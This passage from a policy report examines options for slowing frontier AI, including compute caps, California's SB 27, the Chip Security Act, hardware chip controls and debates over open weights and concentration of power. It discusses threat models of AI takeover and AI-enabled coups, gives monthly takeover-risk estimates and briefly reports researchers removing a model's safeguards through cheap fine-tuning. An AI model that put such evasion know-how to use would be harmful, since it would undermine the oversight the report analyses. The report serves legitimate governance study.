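4. **A limit on risk.** Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government would set a maximum.

The pause is the simplest option and would last only until the government could enforce one of the others. The group recommends starting with either minimum shares or a delay, then moving towards the limit on risk, which is the hardest option to run well. Auditors with the same access as employees would check compliance.

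Even the full pause has loopholes. A company could have its existing model write training data for later use. It could also sell access to an outside firm that produces the data and sells it back, so that the work counts as customer use. The proposal would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data.

Aggressive limits would begin at a milestone the group calls Automated Coder, when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for this milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030. The government would track models' scores on a broad measure, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, to decide when to tighten or relax the limits.

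China's progress limits how long a purely American slowdown can last. The group estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months, but that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn from American models and algorithms. If China came close to overtaking it, the United States could speed up again.

The fourth option would allow far more risk than other dangerous industries accept. As an example, the group suggests limiting each company to roughly a 1 per cent risk of irreversible AI takeover per month. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. If three companies each ran a 1 per cent monthly risk for 18 months, and the risks were independent, the total risk would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁴, or about 42 per cent. The group thinks about 40 per cent is achievable, compared with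 75 per cent at full speed. But a slowdown lengthens the dangerous period. Over 30 months, the same limit would allow a total risk of about 60 per cent, so the government would have to lower the monthly limit as it extended the slowdown.

### California's SB 27

A California bill proposes something similar to the second and third options. State senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026, with Attorney General Rob Bonta as a sponsor. From 1 April 2027, it would let the largest developers devote only a set share of their compute to frontier AI R&D, including training, experiments and running AI agents. For a set period after last changing a model's weights, they could test the model and sell it to customers but could not use it internally to automate that research. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) notes that the bill does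 not yet specify the share or the period.

The limits would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier R&D in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Becker said this would cover the five companies moving fastest, but did not name them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

The limits start on a fixed date, whether or not a dangerous event has occurred. California's Office of Emergency Services would review and adjust them every quarter, and companies could resume faster research if the office relaxed them. From July 2027, the office could also slow progress in other ways or require a minimum share of compute for safety. It would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces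 Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. White adds in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide compute between safety and capabilities.

Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors, so their criticisms carry more weight. They think it might, "quite optimistically", gain a year or so. Their main objection is that both limits exempt models trained with less than 10²⁵ operations. Because algorithms have improved, a new model trained below that threshold can probably outperform the older, larger models that would be allowed after a delay of several months. A company could therefore avoid much of the law by doing its research with small new models.

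Independent verification of the reports would not start until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the limits begin, and the regulator would have no power to audit before then. Each developer could choose the method of counting operations that makes its research look smallest. Startups could do unlimited AI research with a large developer's newest model, and the results might reach that developer.

Another weakness of a percentage cap is that it allows more research as a company buys more chips. A company limited to 20 per cent could triple its chips and then use the equivalent of 60 per cent of its original stock for research. Mowshowitz writes that the bill would also permit speed limits and even absolute limits on capabilities, which could fix this weakness if the state could measure capabilities well.

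Some California legislators want to go further. Mowshowitz reports that another bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans for unsafe systems.

| Lever | Who pulls it | Trigger | How development restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
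| OpenAI's internal halt | OpenAI | An incident | OpenAI decides that its repairs are sufficient |
| Buterin's soft pause | Any of three international bodies | Signs of catastrophic danger | All three bodies sign again |
| Compute Pause Button | Governments under a global agreement | A training run above the limit | Governments raise the limit |
| Ban on large-scale AI research | An international authority | Models or research above a set limit | Governments agree that it is safe |
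| Mutually assured compute destruction | The United States or China | A violation by the other country | Both fall back on stored chips |
| AI Futures Project's domestic options | US government | Automation of software engineering | Government relaxes the limits as it measures capabilities and risk |
| SB 27 | California | A fixed date, then quarterly reviews | State office relaxes the limits |

### How quickly better algorithms offset a cut

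A cut in compute loses its effect as algorithms improve. Suppose a government reduces compute to a fraction *f* of its former level, and algorithms become *a* times more efficient each year. After *t* years, developers can do as much as before the cut when

f × aᵗ = 1, which gives t = ln(1/f) / ln(a).

If *a* is 3, a common estimate for language models up to 2023, a 90 per cent cut (*f* = 0.1) is offset after about 2.1 years.

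Algorithmic progress may now be much faster. Lifland and colleagues' warning about small models gives a rough way to update the figure. If a new model trained with 10²⁵ operations can match a nine-month-old model trained with 10²⁶, algorithms have made up a factor of 10 in nine months, or about 21 over a full year. This is an illustration rather than a measurement, but it shows how sensitive the result is.

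| Cut in compute | Offset if a = 3 | Offset if a = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 years | 9 months |
| 99% | 4.2 years | 18 months |

Buterin's mildest cut would set developers back for the full two years at the older rate, but for nine months at the faster rate.

These figures assume that research on algorithms continues at full speed. It would slow if the cut also covered experiments, because researchers test ideas by training models and increasingly use AI agents that need compute themselves. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion five times faster. If a cut to a tenth likewise made algorithmic progress five times slower, that progress would take about 10 years to offset the cut at the older rate and nearly 4 at the faster one. The delay from a cut made today would probably be shorter, because people still do part of the research and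 would look for ideas they can test with little compute.

A limit on final training runs alone would get little of this benefit, because most R&D compute would remain available. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* therefore recommends a cap on each company's total R&D compute, a tax that rises as the company approaches the cap, and a separate limit on single training runs. A company with an approved safety case could get a higher cap. The tax is for harms that grow gradually, such as social disruption, while the caps are for sudden catastrophes.

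### What happens when a pause ends

Algorithms and chips that improve during a pause create an overhang, a gap between what developers are allowed to build and what they could build. At *a* = 3, algorithms would be nine times more efficient after a two-year pause on large training runs. If the number of chips also doubled, developers could resume with 18 times the effective compute they had before the pause.

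According to the essay on slowing AI, a short pause can do more harm than good. Extra time is most useful in a "critical window", when models are advanced enough for researchers to study the danger but not yet dangerous. A six-month pause before this window adds time when researchers can use it least. Progress rebounds after the pause, and developers may pass through the window faster than if nobody had paused.

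A slowdown that continues through the window avoids this problem. Regulators could raise the caps gradually on a schedule set in advance, or use automatic circuit-breakers that tighten the caps when AI starts to speed up its own development. A complete pause could still be right if danger would arrive suddenly or without good warning signs.

The overhang may also be smaller than this suggests. If a slowdown lasted for years, demand for chips might fall and manufacturers would invest less in new ones. Plan A would have the opposite effect, because it encourages countries to keep building.

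### Secret projects and broken agreements

A global limit gives governments a reason to cheat. One Plan A author estimates that a competent Chinese covert project could divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's compute, and another thinks an American one could divert a similar share.

Such a project has a 200th of the world's compute, so it would need algorithms 200 times more efficient to match what all the world's chips could do when the agreement began. By the formula, that would take 4.8 years at *a* = 3 and 1.8 years at *a* = 20. The project might not have to discover the algorithms itself, since Plan A would publish most of them.

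The same percentage of hidden compute also becomes more dangerous as the world builds more chips. If the world's compute grew 10,000-fold between 2030 and 2040, as in the scenario, 0.5 per cent of it would be 50 times the 2030 total. To keep hidden compute below any fixed amount, inspectors would have to account for an ever larger share of the world's chips.

The agreement might also collapse openly. A Plan A author estimates a 50 per cent chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously weaken in its first ten years, or about 7 per cent a year if the risk were constant. Another author estimates a chance of around 20 per cent that a covert project overtakes the agreement or is about to. If the two risks were independent, the chance of at least one occurring within ten years would be about 60 per cent.

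These are personal estimates that can't be checked, because no agreement of this kind exists. But they come from people who favour the plan, and they suggest that governments should prepare for a collapse as carefully as they look for hidden chips. The second author considers collapse the larger risk because it is much more likely than a covert project and its consequences would be only slightly less bad. This supports Davidson's concern about dry tinder, because a build-up of chips makes a collapse more dangerous.

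### When to start

A government that waits for clear evidence of danger may act too late. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time people agree that AI has fully automated software engineering, AI may already have passed more dangerous milestones. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI better than the best human AI researchers is May 2027, a month after SB 27's limits would begin. Lifland and colleagues therefore fear that the bill offers "too little slowdown, too late", even though taking effect in April would be very fast for a new law.

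The Iran-style proposal deals with this by setting limits well below the dangerous level. Its margin is two to three years, so even if governments believe they have three years and turn out to have one, slow institutions would still have time to respond.

Starting early also has drawbacks. Companies lose revenue, governments may use up public support, and researchers spend the extra time on models that could differ greatly from the dangerous ones. The AI Futures Project's staff disagreed in August about whether to impose strict limits immediately, but they all wanted the government to begin with a moderate version, such as requiring companies to spend 5 to 20 per cent of their compute on safety research, so that officials could learn to enforce the rules before they needed stricter ones.

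### Sparing safety research

One of Plan A's authors estimates the chance of a "great future" at 95 per cent if governments carry out a ten-year Plan A well, 50 per cent if they impose uniform compute caps for ten years without exempting safety research, and 20 per cent if there is no slowdown.

The author explains the large gap between the first two by arguing that the amount of useful safety work matters more than the years gained. Capable AI systems could do much of that work, but a uniform cap would take compute away from them. Researchers also need to study models similar to the ones that worry them, so a long pause before the invention of the transformer would have produced safety research that soon became obsolete. Developers also need spare compute for safer but less efficient designs, such as models that write out their reasoning.

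The 95 per cent figure assumes that the agreement survives and that governments manage it well. If the agreement had a 50 per cent chance of failing, and failure were as bad as never slowing down, the chance of a great future would fall to about 58 per cent. The same calculation for uniform caps gives 35 per cent. Plan A is still better on these assumptions, but a collapse that led to a very fast race could reduce its advantage.

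Regulators can enforce a uniform cap on computing power with little more than a count of chips or operations. To exempt safety research, they must also know what each experiment is for and whether its results could make models more capable. Much research improves both safety and capability. For example, a method that helps a model follow instructions can make it safer and more useful.

The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the code and results of all work done with compute reserved for safety. A company that used this compute to improve its products would pay the full cost but share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors could then check that the company had published the work instead of deciding whether each experiment counted as safety research.

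Publication would sometimes make the research less useful. Safety teams learn most from a company's newest models, but the company would not want to reveal those models' design and might give the teams older code. The group would let auditors approve some redactions as long as companies published any advance in capabilities. To judge this, the auditors would need the complete experiment records. The group would start by requiring about 5 per cent of compute, so that little would be lost if companies misused all of it, and raise this to about 25 per cent once the auditors could show that the requirement was producing real safety research.

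## Controls built into chips and data centres

Hardware-enabled controls are functions in a chip or data centre that report or limit where the hardware is or what it runs. They could give a regulator more information than a count of chips does. Most of them depend on a secret key that the manufacturer stores in each chip. The chip signs messages with this key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip sent a message and that nobody altered it.

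### Checking where a chip is

A location check measures how long a chip takes to reply to a trusted "landmark" server at a known site. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. Signals in fibre-optic cable travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the reply came from at most about 1,000 km away. A chip in Singapore could answer a server in the same city within a few milliseconds. If smugglers had moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, its reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. Smugglers can delay a reply, but they can't speed it up unless they extract the chip's signing key and leave a copy in Singapore.

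The server's operator, which might be the manufacturer, receives the result and can pass it to the exporter or the government. The chip keeps working whatever the result. In a stricter version, called geofencing, it would stop running outside an approved area. Neither version shows who is using the chip, so a chip in Malaysia would still pass if a Chinese company rented it over the internet.

Chip tracking is the function closest to general use, although in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association publicly called tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsors a tracking bill, says staff at Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, told him privately "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put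 nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

Nvidia's own products give Foster some support. Its Fleet Intelligence service, which Converge Digest (2026) reported as generally available in May, collects readings such as temperature, power use and errors from a customer's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. Newsroom America adds that it could indicate which country the chips are in. But customers choose whether to install the software, and Nvidia says its GPUs contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. A smuggler would not install it, so a law or a sales contract would have to require tracking.

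### American law on chip location

The Chip Security Act would create such a duty for exported chips. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). On 8 December, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which would require businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The Chip Security Act is one of three export control measures in the bill (The Business Times, 2026, *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*). Support for these measures grew after lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive about the diversion of chips to China. As of 9 December, the House had not yet voted.

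Representative Bill Huizenga proposed a detailed version for the defence bill in June. Under Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the Commerce Department would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Despite the name, the mechanism need not be in the chip. It could be:

- periodic audits at the buyer's site;
- regular statements from a trusted company that it still controls all its chips;
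- location pings to a landmark server.

Commerce could vary the required mechanisms by region and company, and could keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. The text does not direct Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing or physical changes to chips. It exempts chips inside the United States and chips not meant for data centres.

A law like this could lead to many audits but few pings. Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, so an owner could move chips before the auditors arrive. The Commerce Department could fix this in its rules. The original bill gave the department 180 days instead of a year.

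The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that enforcement would require only ten more full-time staff and $12 million through 2031. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the defence bill would also make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips. This requirement would address chip rental, which no location check can detect.

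### Signed records and metering

Attestation is a signed statement by a hardware device about its own state. In Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, software on the server collects measurements of each GPU's firmware (its built-in low-level software) and settings, and the GPU signs them. Nvidia's verification service compares the measurements with the values expected for that firmware and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand, and a chip that fails the check keeps running. Nvidia offers this check on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper chips. Intel runs a service that can verify some Hopper and Blackwell chips, which gives customers an alternative to Nvidia's verifier.

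A pass shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its firmware, but not what program the chip ran. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes research systems that come closer to showing this. One, TALOS, continuously checks that a program comes from an approved file and behaves as expected. Its developers built prototypes on secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor that the rest of the machine cannot read. Most enclaves run on ordinary processors, and in one test that Gomes cites, GPUs were on average 12 times faster. Signed records of everything a frontier cluster runs are therefore still a research goal.

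Metering counts the operations a chip performs and assigns them to a job. A regulator would receive the totals, and the chip could either keep running or slow down when it reached an allowance. Fleet Intelligence already measures how busy each GPU is, which allows a rough estimate of operations, but the customer controls the software, and the readings do not separate training from inference. Gomes describes verifying total training compute at scale as an active area of research.

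### Licences, links and locked models

**Expiring licences** are signed files stored on the chip, each with an end date that the chip checks against a trusted internal clock. The chip sends nothing while the licence is valid, so the licensing authority receives information about it only at renewal. After the end date, the chip slows down or stops. Vitalik Buterin's proposed pause would use licences that last a week. Keyfort, a research system, adds a secure clock and protection against restoring old records to an experimental processor in about 750 lines of code. Nvidia says its GPUs have no kill switches, which implies that they do not enforce such licences.

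**Limits on linking chips.** Frontier training needs thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. A chip can measure how fast it sends data to other chips, or identify those chips, and refuse fast connections beyond a limit. A fixed speed cap needs no outside signal, and manufacturers know how to build one. After American export rules of October 2022 restricted chips with very fast links, Nvidia sold China the A800, which linked to other chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of the A100's 600. A proposed design would allow fast links only within an approved group of chips, large enough to serve customers but too small for frontier training. New methods of training over slow connections would weaken both kinds of limit.

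**Binding a model to approved machines.** The developer encrypts the weights, and a key server releases the decryption key only to a machine that passes attestation. The machine can then run the model, but its owner can't make a usable copy. Prototypes do this for small models. Keyfort can move a protected program to another machine with 0.7 seconds of downtime, but only if the program holds at most 16 kilobytes of data. A model with a trillion two-byte weights is about 125 million times that limit. Binding can't protect weights that someone has already published in readable form.

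### One training run, from registration to record

Gomes's main example of a complete system is FlexHEG, a proposal to seal the AI chip and a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor would check the chip's work against rules that authorised parties could update.

Suppose a company buys 50,000 such chips. As each chip leaves the factory, a regulator records its public key, buyer and destination in a register. When the chips arrive, pings confirm their location and attestation confirms which firmware they are running.

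The company starts a training run under a job number. The guarantee processors record a fingerprint of the starting weights (a short code that changes if any weight changes) and begin counting operations. Each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, so the cluster performs 5 × 10¹⁹. Every hour, each chip signs its running total. The counter cannot go backwards, which stops the company from hiding a day of heavy computation by restoring an older record.

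The run ends after 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. Software in a secure enclave adds up the 50,000 totals and issues one signed record, which lists the chips, the fingerprints of the starting and final weights, and a total of about 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. The regulator checks the signatures, looks for missing chips or hours, and compares the total with the 10²⁶ threshold in the American state laws. It does this without learning anything about the company's data or methods. Because the run is over the threshold, the company takes on the duties of a frontier developer.

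The company could try to avoid the threshold by splitting the run into two 15-day jobs of about 6.5 × 10²⁵ operations each. The fingerprints would reveal the split, because the first job's final weights would match the second job's starting weights. But changing a single weight between the jobs would break the match, so the rule would also have to require every large run to start from either random weights or weights that have their own record.

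Chips outside the register are a bigger problem. If the company did a third of the training on them, every signature would be valid and the total would still be too low.

### Governing hardware instead of models

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites such techniques in arguing against restricting open-weight models. Most countries can't train a frontier model. The United States has about three quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15 per cent. Published weights let other countries adapt a model on their own machines without depending on a foreign company.

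In this view, restrictions push people towards less visible sources without stopping them. American prosecutors announced in December 2025 that they had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent suspected or had evidence that their employees used prohibited AI tools. Users can also remove safeguards from closed models. In one experiment that Gomes cites, researchers did this through OpenAI's fine-tuning service with ten examples, for less than $0.20.

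Like Sastry and colleagues, Gomes prefers to control chips, and would start with three rules:

1. Training runs above a compute threshold would produce a signed record.
2. The most capable models would run only on approved machines.
3. Chips would check in regularly, and those that failed to do so would lose some capability.

The argument is persuasive for large training runs but weaker for misuse of models that people can already download. A 20-cent fine-tuning job is far too small to trigger the first rule, and Gomes criticises the EU's compute thresholds for missing this kind of fine-tuning. Many small open models also run on ordinary laptops, which the rules would not cover. A company that offers fine-tuning through an API can at least inspect the training examples and close the account.

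The second rule also conflicts with Gomes's own definition of open weights, which includes being able to run a model without depending on a central provider. If a model runs only on approved machines, whoever approves them becomes a central provider. This is a different kind of openness, though it may still be better than a closed model for a country with its own approved data centre.

### Old chips, offline sites and false alarms

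Gomes accepts that existing chips will work for years without these controls, and compares the transition to the phase-out of leaded petrol, which also took years. If the world's stock of AI compute doubled every year and every new chip had the controls, uncontrolled chips would fall to an eighth of the total within three years. But they would still provide as much computing power as before, and better algorithms would let them do more with it. The transition would therefore make ordinary evasion harder long before it ruled out a covert project that had stockpiled old hardware.

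Military bases and some industrial sites keep their computers off the internet. Such sites could use expiring licences delivered by courier, and inspectors could visit. Violations would take longer to detect, so a site with a 90-day licence might break the rules for nearly 90 days before anyone could respond.

Chips in legitimate use will also fail checks because of congested networks, repairs or faulty firmware. If one chip in a thousand failed each day for a harmless reason, the 50,000-chip cluster would have 50 false alarms a day. Slowing those 50 chips immediately could hold up the whole training run, because the chips have to wait for one another. Gomes warns that false alarms would drive users to uncontrolled hardware, and so proposes that chips that miss a check-in lose some capability instead of shutting down. Huizenga's text similarly allows a reasonable time for repairs before a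 company must report a failed check. A longer grace period reduces disruption but gives a smuggler more time before a failed check has consequences.

### Are chip rules a surveillance state?

Plan A, the proposed American–Chinese agreement, would require chip factories, buyers and data centres to register and accept inspections. Owners would need permission to resell chips, and the chips would eventually contain software that let either government stop them from running. Critics called this an Orwellian dystopia. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan's scenario, disputes this in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, published on Astral Codex Ten.

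Alexander compares the rules to American regulation of addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies register and accept inspections, and each sale goes into a state database, yet a month's supply costs $14. He admits that the system causes shortages and a lot of paperwork, but says it has not made the country a police state. He guesses that Plan A would raise chip prices by a few per cent and make chipmaking one of the most heavily regulated industries. He adds that in January 2026 the Trump administration required chipmakers to verify their customers' identities, certify security at the sites using the chips and submit chips for independent testing, and that hardly anyone protested.

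The comparison works well for registration and inspection, but less so for the power to halt chips. Neither a drug inspector nor a foreign government can disable pills that a patient has already bought. Gomes cites warnings that hardware controls would let governments shut down computing they find inconvenient, and that even allies might avoid chips with a remote off-switch.

Much of the dispute concerns personal computers. Alexander says the rules would not affect them, since an H100 costs about $40,000 and weaker chips are inefficient for training. The largest training run spread across separate sites reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and it used AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers. If production of consumer hardware were heading for twice its current level, the plan suggests limiting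 sales through tradable permits or redesigning consumer chips so that they can't train AI. Alexander expects production to reach that point in the mid-2030s at current growth rates.

That last step alarmed several commenters on Astral Codex Ten. One had built a home computer from old server parts in 2016 and did not want restrictions on what owners can do with such machines. Others pointed out that graphics and AI use the same basic arithmetic, so any chip that can do one can do the other. Defenders of the plan answered that consumer chips would only have to be too slow to matter for AI training. They also noted that laws often draw arbitrary lines, such as the limit on rodent hairs in apple butter.

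Another commenter predicted that chipmakers would design products just below the line, that those products would become the cheapest way to train AI, and that regulators would keep widening the rules in response. Something similar has already happened with export controls. The A800 complied with the 2022 limit on data-centre chips, so a year later, in October 2023, the United States replaced that limit with a rule that covered both the A800 and the RTX 4090, a consumer gaming card. The new rule restricted sales to China and a number of other countries, but Americans could still buy the card.

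Home computers are of little use for training AI in 2026. One commenter found that renting out a gaming card for AI work would earn a few dollars a month, barely more than the cost of electricity. Another wanted to exempt anything that runs on an ordinary household socket. Legislators could reassure owners by adopting that exemption and allowing only a new law to narrow it. This would work unless better algorithms made household hardware dangerous.

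### Who holds the keys

A licensed chip checks only that the right authority has signed its licence. The same hardware can therefore apply one limit to everyone or give each user different permissions, depending on which licences the key holders sign.

| Function | As a uniform limit | As selective permission |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | Every exported chip reports in the same way | Rules differ by country and company |
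| Attestation | Every chip needs approved firmware | Some owners may run only approved programs |
| Metering | One threshold covers all training runs | Approved companies get larger allowances |
| Expiring licence | One signature renews all chips | Each licence names a chip and its owner |
| Limit on links | All chips have the same speed cap | Approved clusters get faster links |
| Model binding | Any untampered machine can run the model | Only listed customers' machines can run it |

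In 2026 Nvidia controls attestation for its own chips, because their certificates trace back to the company. Under FlexHEG, anyone from a chip's owner to a group of states could set the rules. Gomes wants to require several parties to sign before anyone can slow chips or revoke licences. Independent auditors would see a log of every such action, and the rules would expire unless the parties renewed them.

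Buterin's design requires signatures from all three bodies to keep the chips running, so any one of them can stop the chips alone. If two signatures were enough, no single body could abuse this power, but a body that noticed a catastrophe coming would have to persuade another before it could stop the chips.

A uniform system could also become selective later. Location checks and metering need each chip to have its own identity. A firmware update could then replace the shared licence with individual ones, letting the authority refuse licences to a particular company or university. To prevent this, the same group of signatories would have to approve firmware updates, and at least one of them would have to be willing to reject one like this.

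## Commercial secrecy, open models and who gains power

Whoever licenses AI chips can decide who has access to computing power. A company that keeps its weights and research secret has similar power over its customers and rivals. Secrecy also protects the revenue that pays for the models, so rules about who may see research or use a model affect both how much companies invest and who ends up in control.

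### What commercial secrecy pays for

Frontier AI is extremely expensive. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Investors accept such commitments because they expect sales to follow. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by that August. It also describes a widespread fear that cheap open-weight models will do much of the same work and destroy the leading companies' profit margins.

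A company that keeps its model's weights private can also watch its users. Astral Codex Ten describes a mass shooting that killed eight people in Canada in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account months earlier over posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees reportedly discussed whether to tell the police, but the company's leaders decided that the posts did not show a credible or imminent plan. If the attacker had used a downloaded model, nobody else would have seen the posts. But OpenAI made its decision in private, by its own standard, and the public learned of it only after the attack.

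The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that the market rewards safety too, because customers want models that follow instructions. This is true of faults that customers notice, but less true of dangers that appear only in later models or that fall on people who never bought the product, such as the victims of a cyberattack.

Competition also discourages caution. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that each company can slow only its own work, so one that pauses alone may lose its place without making the world safer. They propose a first step that would leave trade secrets intact. Each company would name the person who can stop a training run or a release, and publish how long it takes to build a system and how long to check it. This would show whether anyone has the authority and time to object. It would not give outsiders the power to stop anything. The researchers would leave that power to later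 contracts and laws.

### Publishing the methods and selling the models

The AI Futures Project would let companies keep selling access to their models but make them publish nearly all their research. It accepts that this would cut the leading companies' profits, since unpublished algorithms are their main advantage over competitors. In its scenario, about ten companies in three to six countries have at least a quarter of the leading company's compute by 2035. Customers who distrust one company or government could then go elsewhere.

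Boaz Barak of OpenAI disagrees with parts of Plan A but welcomes its push for "increased transparency and diffusion". He contrasts the plan with safety policies that lock down information and reserve frontier models for AI companies, the government and chosen partners. Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes him in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*.

A published method is useful only to those with enough compute to run it. If two companies have the same recipe but one has five times as much compute, it can train in one month a model that takes the other five. Publication alone would therefore shift the advantage from companies with better secrets to companies with more chips. The AI Futures Project's plan spreads power mainly because, in addition to publication, it caps capabilities, which gives smaller companies time to reach the same level, and gives a share of compute to less powerful countries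 that join.

Scott Alexander worries that a government could ban new open-weight models, which would concentrate power, without also imposing a duty to publish research, which would spread it. Legislators could reduce this risk by putting both measures in one law and making the ban lapse if publication stops. Alexander also doubts that competition between countries would protect users, because foreign companies usually comply when the United States tells them to block American customers.

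### Keeping the strongest models in a small circle

Supporters of restriction argue that a few months of exclusive access let trusted people prepare. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, call this period a "governance window". Large organisations can learn how a powerful model behaves and design safeguards before everyone has a similar one. Some supporters also want to preserve a national lead. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said that the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how far democracies can slow down.

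Gundlach and colleagues warn that the same window allows small groups to accumulate power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how this could happen. Executives or officials might demand exclusive use of the best systems, citing security or productivity. Once AI was better than people at AI research, the leading project could use it to widen its lead. In the extreme case, one person would command millions of superintelligent systems, which could also speed up military research.

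The American trusted-partner list is a much milder form of exclusive access, but it still gives some businesses tools that their competitors lack. The danger increases with what those with early access are allowed to do with it. A bank that gets a model three months early to repair its software gains an advantage that mostly ends when others get the model, but a company that uses those months to build its next model can begin the next round of development with a larger lead. This is a good reason to permit short exclusive access for repairs while limiting how much more capable a company's internal models may be than those it sells, as the AI Futures Project also recommends.

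Public access to a chatbot does not remove this danger. The group points out that in a constitutional crisis, the company or government that controls the servers could change the model's instructions or cut customers off, regardless of the terms of service.

### The objection to state power

Ramez Naam accepts that Plan A is meant to prevent authoritarianism but calls its proposals "profoundly authoritarian". He thinks they violate at least the spirit of the US Constitution's protections for speech and against unreasonable searches. He supports outside audits and more transparency, but wants power divided among private companies, governments and citizens.

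Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that the plan fixes too much in advance and amounts to nationalising the industry. He would rather let institutions respond to problems as they appear. He also observes that people's reactions depend largely on whether they most fear the power of AI systems, companies or governments.

The AI Futures Project replies that slowing down would allow more trial and error by giving society ten extra years to test rules before superintelligence. Companies would stay private, and several of the limits would work through tradable permits. The group also argues that the government already has most of the powers its critics fear. A president can direct companies under the Defense Production Act or block a model with export controls, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026. Public research would at least let citizens judge the government's reasons.

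The last point is strong because nobody outside the government could check the evidence for the June order. The claim that governments would gain little new power is less convincing. Today, officials who want stored conversations must generally demand them from a company and have a legal basis for the demand. Under Plan A, monitoring equipment would already be in the data centres, and both governments could reach far more of the traffic.

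Mowshowitz answers Naam differently, arguing that Naam compares Plan A with a future in which AI develops at full speed and nothing goes badly wrong. In his view, if the likely alternative is a disaster, or a single company with overwhelming power, a free society may have to accept some restrictions to survive. He does not endorse every restriction in the plan, and he concedes that such a plan would be a serious mistake if superintelligence were not coming before 2050.

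Much of the dispute therefore depends on how capable people expect AI to become. Naam says he would change his mind if he saw evidence of very fast progress, a risk of losing control, and AI systems plausibly inclined to act against people. He thinks runaway software improvement is unlikely because extra computing power brings steeply diminishing returns. Vitalik Buterin is uncertain. He says he would join the critics if he were sure that AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to Plan A's position if he were sure that superintelligence was coming in 2030.

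### Stopping instead of sharing

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. He still doubts it would work, because he expects people who study AI safety with the help of AI systems to converge on wrong answers and to push ahead when they should stop.

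Soares prefers Plan S, the ban on large-scale AI research, but he thinks Plan A could be useful because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to a shutdown. A shutdown would settle the dispute over publishing new frontier methods, since companies would not be developing any. But existing models would remain, and someone would still have to decide who could use them.

The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to the idea of a shutdown but thinks it would be hard to agree on and unstable over time. Under Plan A, governments and citizens would receive growing economic benefits, which would give them a reason to keep the deal. The disagreement is about whether a shutdown is more likely to collapse than a slow, open programme is to end with people trusting an unsafe system. A government that can't tell would do well to gather the evidence an open programme produces while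 keeping the ability to stop development.

### A switch for everyone or a switch for some

Buterin distinguishes pause buttons that stop everyone from those that let a few powerful actors cut off people they disapprove of "while exempting themselves". He thinks the second kind concentrates power far more. He prefers Plan A's threat of mutual compute destruction, if it works, because any of two to five governments could shut down the world's AI, but none could shut down only its enemies' AI.

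An official who can revoke one company's licence loses almost nothing by doing so, and may use that power to settle a political quarrel. If the official also had to switch off the government's own systems, they would have a reason to wait for a real emergency. The same reasoning applies to Buterin's soft pause.

A pause that applies to everyone can still favour some over others, depending on how it limits compute. If one country has 60 units of compute and another has 10, a 90 per cent cut leaves them with 6 and 1. The ratio is unchanged, but if a frontier training run needs at least 2 units, only the larger country can still do one. A cap of 1 unit each would instead remove the larger country's lead.

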